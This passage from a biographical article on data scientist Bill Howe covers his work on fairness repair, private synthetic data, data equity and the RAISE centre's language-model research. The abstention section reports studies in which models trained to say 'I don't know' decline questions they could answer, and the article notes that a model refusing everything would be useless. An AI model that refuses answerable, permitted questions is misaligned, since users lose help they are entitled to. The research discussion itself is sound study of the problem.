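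They proved that a classifier that accurately learns the repaired data will be justifiably fair. However, Capuchin applies a stricter test to the data than the definition of justifiable fairness requires. College II would fail this test because men and women have different admission rates within each department. Capuchin would therefore alter the records of a fair process, unless the data included qualifications and the user labelled them admissible.

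The team tested the repairs on two datasets that fairness researchers often use. One of them, Adult, has about 48,000 records, which the team used to train a classifier to predict whether someone has a high income. The researchers treated education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. They measured bias by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same admissible values. A partial repair with the solver removed almost half of this bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%. Training on the admissible columns alone reduced bias about as much as the repairs did, but made the predictions much less accurate.

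The other dataset was ProPublica's, with about 7,000 defendants. All the repair methods reduced bias there too, and some made the classifiers slightly more accurate. The researchers also found that, among defendants with similar charges and prior convictions, the racial gap in the odds of a high-risk COMPAS score was about twice the gap in the odds of reoffending.

These results depend heavily on which attributes count as admissible. The COMPAS test treated prior convictions as admissible. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, those residents will have more convictions, and Capuchin will not correct the difference. Salimi, Howe and Suciu say that the choice expresses social norms and belongs to the user. That is reasonable, but a user who labels every attribute except race admissible can get a system approved as long as it does not use race itself.

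### Testing published findings on private data

By the early 2020s, the accuracy of differentially private data was publicly disputed. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and critics said the noise it added distorted population totals and worsened the underrepresentation of minorities. Census figures help determine how much money communities receive for services such as Medicaid and housing vouchers.

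Researchers usually judged synthetic data by simple measures, such as whether its averages and correlations stayed close to those of the original data. In *Epistemic Parity*, Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022) asked whether scientists would have reached the same conclusions using the synthetic data. Lucas Rosenblatt of NYU led the project, Howe and Stoyanovich were its senior authors, and several co-authors were students at the Ukrainian Catholic University.

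The team chose recent social science papers that used four large public studies and turned the papers' claims into statements that software could check. One paper, for instance, reported that young people who tried marijuana before alcohol or cigarettes were more likely to be male. The researchers first had to reproduce each result on the real data. They attempted 14 papers and succeeded, at least in part, with eight. Each paper took at least 30 hours, often because its authors had not explained how they prepared the data.

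They then made synthetic versions of the data with six programs, called synthesizers, at six levels of privacy from ε = 0.05 to ε = 7.4. They trained each synthesizer ten times at each level and drew 25 datasets from each trained version. Epistemic parity is the share of these datasets in which a finding still holds. Most findings counted as holding if two quantities stayed in the same order, even if the gap between them changed.

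Five of the eight papers did well. All six synthesizers preserved every finding in two of them, and five did so in a third. In each of the other two, a single finding defeated every synthesizer. The remaining three papers were harder:

- A study of high-school football and later depression used 27 variables that were only weakly related, and only one synthesizer did convincingly well.
- A study of bias in predicting mathematics scores used 57 variables. Four synthesizers could not handle it in the time allowed, but the other two preserved all its findings.
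- The marijuana study had only six variables but nearly 300,000 records, and two synthesizers did reasonably well.

Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that the marijuana data were difficult because a large sample is sensitive to noise in its counts. This is puzzling, since the same noise should matter less when the counts are larger. The level of privacy also had surprisingly little effect. Relaxing it did not help with the difficult findings, and the team suspects that the choice of which relationships to model matters more than the amount of noise.

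The results are encouraging for small tables, with some reservations. Each synthesizer received only the columns that the original study had used, out of thousands in some cases, but someone exploring new data would not know in advance which columns to keep. Many findings compared just two numbers, and these would hold in the synthetic data about half the time by chance. The team acknowledges that the method also does not measure false discoveries, which are findings that scientists would have made from the synthetic data but not from the real data.

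The paper was runner-up for best paper in the experiments and benchmarks track of the 2023 VLDB database conference. DataSynthesizer had put a strong privacy guarantee first, but Rosenblatt and colleagues now wanted methods that guarantee useful results and manage the remaining privacy risk partly through policy and accountability. That approach might suit a social science archive whose users have signed agreements, but it is harder to defend for data that anyone can download.

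### Data equity

A synthetic table can preserve every finding in the original and still leave out people whom nobody counted. Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich used the term data equity for this wider set of problems, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave them plenty of examples. Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, in *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore* (2021), describe governments and employers making urgent decisions from unreliable data without the usual checks. The three authors distinguish four kinds of equity, which they set out in *The Many Facets of Data Equity* the same year:

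- *Representation equity* concerns whether the data include everyone they should. Testing for COVID-19 was sparse in many poor and minority neighbourhoods, so their cases were more likely to go unrecorded.
- *Feature equity* concerns whether the data contain the columns needed to study each group. About half of reported US cases lacked information on race and ethnicity.
- *Access equity* concerns who can use the data. Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich (2020) cite a British arrangement that originally let companies, including Palantir, train models on health service data and profit from them.
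- *Outcome equity* concerns who gains or loses once a system is in use.

The missing information on race shows why the second kind matters. In Chicago, where figures by race existed, Black residents were 30% of the population and nearly 70% of those who died, a disparity nobody could have seen without those figures. The four terms have had some influence outside computer science, and the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Data Equity* (2024) uses them in its guidance for organisations.

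Howe's largest project in this area is the Transportation Data Equity Initiative, which the US Department of Transportation funded with $11.5 million. UW computer scientist Anat Caspi leads it, and Howe is co-principal investigator and engineering lead. The project focuses particularly on disabled travellers. Ordinary street maps often lack the details that wheelchair users need, which is a problem of feature equity. Students had earlier worked on this problem for Seattle in the first summer of Data Science for Social Good.

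Collecting such details by hand across a state would be slow, so Caspi, Howe and their colleagues have also studied how to infer pedestrian paths from images. One of their benchmarks tests whether the resulting maps are good enough for route planning, since a single missing crossing can make an otherwise accurate map useless to a traveller. Howe's CV dates the grant to 2021–2025. TDEI's *Bill Howe* page still lists him as engineering lead, but it is unclear whether the work has received further funding since then.

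## The RAISE centre, research on language models and present role

In early 2021, Howe founded the RAISE research centre with two colleagues at the Information School, Tanu Mitra and Chirag Shah. Mitra studies misinformation and other problems on social platforms, and Shah studies how people look for information. Howe had spent years studying whether people could rely on data, and he now began to study whether they could rely on large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots.

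### The centre and its aims

The University of Washington spells out RAISE in two ways. It announced one guest talk under the heading *Responsible AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE)* (2021) and another under *Responsibility in AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE) to Host Ece Kamar* (2022). Howe uses "Responsible" on his homepage and "Responsibility" in his CV, and the centre's website uses "Responsibility".

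More than 40 students, postdoctoral fellows and faculty took part in the first seminar, in spring 2021, according to *UW Team Launches Center for Responsibility in AI Systems & Experiences* (Keller, 2021). Emily Keller worked under Howe as Urbanalytics' programme manager, so hers is an inside account. The seminar's subjects included the environmental impact and financial cost of language models. One early project was EquiTensors, which Howe developed with his doctoral student An Yan to combine varied datasets about a city into a form that other programs can use fairly. Another was a set of tools for checking whether search and recommendation systems spread misleading information.

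RAISE has few staff of its own. Its *People* page lists the three founders, 14 affiliates, a communications manager and a student organiser. The affiliates include Andrew Connolly, the astronomer who now directs the eScience Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models. According to RAISE's *Talks & events* page, Bender presented her book *The AI Con* at the seminar in April 2025, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton spoke on "AI as Normal Technology" a month later. Speakers from Microsoft, Google and IBM also appeared in the series.

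The centre's website lists no funder, and at least some of the money comes through individual projects. Howe's group paid for one survey paper with help from the NSF, the US defence research agency DARPA and two UW funds. Howe also led a $200,000 grant from Cisco for 2021–2023 on testing public-sector AI with partly synthetic data, though his CV does not connect it to RAISE. His role at the centre is also unclear. He is the only one of the three founders listed as faculty director, but RAISE elsewhere calls all three "co-founding director" and does not describe the faculty director's duties.

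Howe calls his current subject the "epistemological foundations of AI". Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, including what justifies a belief and when to trust someone else's word. RAISE uses the phrase to cover how AI systems generate and justify claims, how errors arise, when a system should decline to answer, how it should express uncertainty and how explanations can help people oversee it. Howe taught a course with this title in spring 2024 and lectured on "Epistemic Issues in Data Science" as early as 2017.

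This research serves the aim, stated on Howe's homepage, of making AI safer where markets do little to make it so. The homepage doesn't explain why markets fall short, but one likely reason is that a county agency or a five-person laboratory is too small a customer to influence how a company designs its models. Judging by the papers that followed, "safer" seems to mean mainly more reliable. Those papers mostly use exam questions and ordinary chatbot users, however, so their value to an agency or laboratory is still largely inferred.

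### When a model should decline to answer

Language models often give false answers with complete confidence. A model can avoid some of these errors by abstaining, or declining to answer. Howe's doctoral student Bingbing Wen led *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention that appeared in a computational linguistics journal in 2025. Howe's CV lists the survey as *The Art of Refusal*.

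Wen and colleagues bring together three reasons for abstaining that researchers had usually studied separately. For a question x and a draft answer y, a system scores

- a(x), how far anyone could answer the question as asked,
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in its answer, and
- h, how well the question and the answer fit human values such as safety and privacy.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, it combines the scores using a rule its designer chooses. If someone asks a benefits agency's chatbot, "Will I qualify next year?" without giving their income, a(x) is low, and the chatbot should ask for it even if it has perfect information about the regulations. Most real questions will fall between these extremes, so the framework is more useful for sorting the problems than for deciding cases.

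Abstention is also harder to measure than it seems. Suppose the chatbot receives 100 questions and should answer 70 of them. It answers 50 of the 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 10. Of the other 30, it declines 25 and answers five. So 25 of its 35 refusals are justified (71%), and 50 of its 65 answers are correct (77%). A chatbot that refused every question would never give a wrong answer but would be useless. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures together.

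They found that training a model on examples of "I don't know" makes it abstain more, including on questions it could have answered. Studies disagreed on whether models trained this way also abstain more on new subjects. In one study, models abstained less often when predicting elections in Africa and Asia, though they had no better grounds for an answer there.

### Whether models know how confident to be

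A system that abstains when its confidence is low needs a good estimate of that confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three 2024 models (Meta's Llama 3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o) with human test-takers, who tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. Chenjun Xu and Wen jointly led the work, and Howe was the last of six authors.

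Xu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. Researchers usually ask a model to answer a question and state its confidence in the same response. The team separated the two tasks in a method they call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. One prompt showed the model ten questions and asked it to estimate, without answering them, how many it could get right. Another prompt asked only for the answers.

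To score the estimates, they sorted them into ten bins by confidence and computed

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. A model that is always 90% confident and right half the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 40 points. The method helped greatly on expert chemistry, where the models got only about a third of the questions right, but hurt two of the three on college biology, where they got about nine in ten right:

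| ECE, in points | Expert chemistry, usual prompt | Expert chemistry, answer-free | College biology, usual prompt | College biology, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.7 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8 | 21.7 | 4.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The method had the lowest error of any tested for every model in all three expert subjects. Xu and colleagues say it cut GPT-4o's average error by 58.4% compared with the usual prompt. Their subject-by-subject figures, however, give about 43% for GPT-4o and 58.4% for Claude, so they seem to have swapped the two averages.

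A fairer test of separating the tasks is to compare the answer-free method with a quiz-style prompt, which also asks for a score out of ten but has the model answer at the same time. Averaged over the same figures, the error fell from 17.9 points with the quiz-style prompt to 13.2 with the answer-free method for GPT-4o, and from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude, so the separation itself seems to help.

Llama and Claude gave similar estimates whether the questions were easy or hard, and the new method mainly lowered them, so the results do not show that the models had become better judges of their own knowledge. Lower estimates help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, as the table shows. GPT-4o's estimates did follow difficulty more closely. Xu and colleagues suspect that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but say they do not know the mechanism.

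The team also asked the models to play different people. All three expressed more confidence as an "expert" and less as a "layman", but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude were less confident when playing women than men, and less confident when playing people under 25 or over 54 than people aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o showed little difference. The paper is inconsistent about race. Its list of contributions describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion describes most models as becoming underconfident in that role.

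The method is limited for abstention because an estimate of six out of ten does not show which four questions to decline. Later research has made progress with confidence scores for single answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who cite Wen's survey as background, compared two approaches in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One trains the model itself to abstain. The other lets it answer everything, then withholds answers whose estimated confidence falls below a threshold.

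Zhang and colleagues found that a leading method of the first kind had seemed better mainly because the training improved its answers. When both approaches declined the same share of questions, they were about equally good at picking out those the starting model had got wrong, which on average made up about 84% of the questions each declined. Training a model only for accuracy and then applying a threshold gave error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three kinds of abstention training.

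An agency that can tolerate few mistakes could also raise the threshold without retraining the model. But the tests covered only factual questions, so they are relevant to the confidence part of Wen's framework and don't show what to do about unclear or harmful requests.

### What users want from an answer

People differ in how cautious they want a model to be and in what else they want from its answers. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) examines how users try to express these preferences. Nicholas Clark led the work, with Hua Shen, Howe and Mitra.

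Clark and colleagues describe a user's preferences as a profile with three parts, E = ⟨r, p, t⟩. The number r runs from 0, for someone who would rather miss something than read anything false, to 1, for someone who wants maximum coverage and tolerates errors. The second part, p, ranks possible responses, and t is a list of yes-or-no choices about aids such as citations. The system also has a profile, and a problem arises when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, d(E_user, E_system) > θ. They do not specify how to measure the distance or set the threshold, so nobody can yet compute whether a chatbot's profile is close enough to a user's.

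The more practical part of the paper is a list of ten challenges. Four concern accuracy and coverage:

- reducing the need for skill in writing prompts
- abstaining at the right times
- covering a suitable range of viewpoints
- avoiding excessive hedging

Another four concern fitting the answer to the user, including resolving ambiguous questions and not simply agreeing. The last two are sending a question to a better tool when there is one and providing citations users can check.

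To see whether users cared about these challenges, the team collected 128 custom instructions, the standing requests that people give to ChatGPT or Claude, from comments on Reddit. The team used GPT-4o to label the challenges in each instruction, and two people checked the labels. Of the instructions, 92.1% addressed at least one challenge and 80.3% addressed several. Clark and colleagues call this "strong empirical validation", which is too generous. People who post their instructions on Reddit are unusually keen users, and the team had GPT-4o look for these ten challenges, so the labelling could not have identified any others.

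The instructions are more revealing because they show what users believe about the models. Some users told the model to stop apologising or adding disclaimers. Others typed what look like software settings, such as "temperature: 0.2", although typing this into a chat does not change the setting. Many told the model to act as an expert, which in Xu's experiments made models sound more confident without making them more accurate.

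The team also reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents and product features as of early 2025. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour touched on all ten challenges, and Anthropic's material covered several. Neither company offered specific controls for citations, uncertainty or the balance of viewpoints, or any way to check that the model had followed a preference. Clark and colleagues propose lasting settings for each of these, with marks in the answer to show how the settings affected it. They did not build or test this design, so it is uncertain whether people would use it.

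### Small models that users can run themselves

RAISE also promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt without depending on the company that made them. Robert Wolfe, another of Howe's doctoral students, led the group's main paper on the subject, *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024), with Howe as the last of eleven authors. Its main finding, stated in the subtitle, is that open-weight models "are competitive with ChatGPT even in low-resource settings". The team also adapted models with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing a model and training only a small set of added numbers. Wen and colleagues reported that models that had done worse at the task tended to gain more in their ability to abstain. Howe won an Information Schools Strategic Research Initiative award for a related proposal on evaluating and deploying small trainable add-ons for generative AI.

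The ChatGPT of early 2024 is now easy to beat, but more recent comparisons suggest that the argument still holds for many tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models against GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model from 2025, on 30 tasks that mostly required using software tools. Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's small open models, came within half a percentage point of GPT-5 overall and cost about a fifteenth as much when run on a Mac. GPT-5 was better at long plans with several constraints, but neither model was reliable at them. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap with the best closed systems is wider than this test shows.

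A small model is enough for some research tasks. *Can AI interview?* (2026) found that a small open-weight model interviewing people by chat got answers as relevant as those non-expert human interviewers got. The study recommends such models partly because researchers can run them locally, but warns that the makers of many of them, including Mistral, do not document their training data. Open weights also help with abstention. The best confidence estimates in Zhang's tests came from reading a model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow.

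Howe's students have continued to study what models get wrong. In 2023, Wolfe led a paper with Howe that found sexual objectification bias in models trained on images and text from the web. In 2025, Bin Han led a paper on whether language models can combine spatial data, Yiwei Yang led one on whether models that process images generalise beyond misleading patterns in their training, and Lucas Rosenblatt led one on what someone with partial information can infer from a language model.

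### Public positions

Howe has made few public statements on AI policy. His CV lists an invited opinion piece in the *Seattle Times*, "Protect the public from bias in automated decision systems", whose title fits his 2017 warning about institutional bias.

In March 2019 Howe commented on a programme in which Amazon and the NSF each planned to spend $10 million on research into fairness in AI. The first call offered up to $7.6 million, half of it from Amazon. Howe told the *Seattle Times* that both the money and Amazon's involvement were "really quite huge". He said it was the first such funding expressly for fairness in AI and had been "a long time coming". *Government Technology* reprinted the article as *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*.

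Others objected that Amazon sold the kind of systems the researchers would examine. Nicholas Weber, a colleague of Howe's at the Information School who later co-wrote *Laboratory-Scale AI*, said the company was "piggybacking" on the NSF's system of peer review. Researchers who wanted to avoid a conflict of interest might have to give up federal money in their own field. Sarah Roberts of UCLA compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. The NSF replied that its partnerships protected the independence of research, and the call for proposals barred Amazon from any part in choosing the winners.

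Even with that safeguard, Amazon would learn who had applied, and winners could consult its researchers and send students there as interns. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported a further concern that Amazon could review budgets and negotiate terms before signing its part of an award. Howe's published remarks do not address the conflict of interest. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* announced 13 more projects in a later round of the programme.

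Neither Howe's homepage nor his CV sets out a position on how governments should regulate AI, or on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

### Present posts

Besides his professorship and adjunct posts, Howe is faculty director of RAISE, director of Urbanalytics and a senior data science fellow at the eScience Institute. He is also a former associate director of the institute, as its page on him states, though his UW News profile still lists him in that post. His homepage lists him on the steering committee of the Center for Statistics in the Social Sciences, while his CV gives his term there as 2017–2023 in one place and "2015–present" in another.

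In 2025, Howe's CV listed eight current doctoral students, including Wen, Wolfe and Bernease Herman, who had earlier worked under him as a data scientist at the eScience Institute. He joined the university's Graduate Council in 2023 and has served on it since. Since 2019, he has also been on the steering committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on the social effects of computing systems. In 2022–2023, he joined a working group on how the conference reviews papers.
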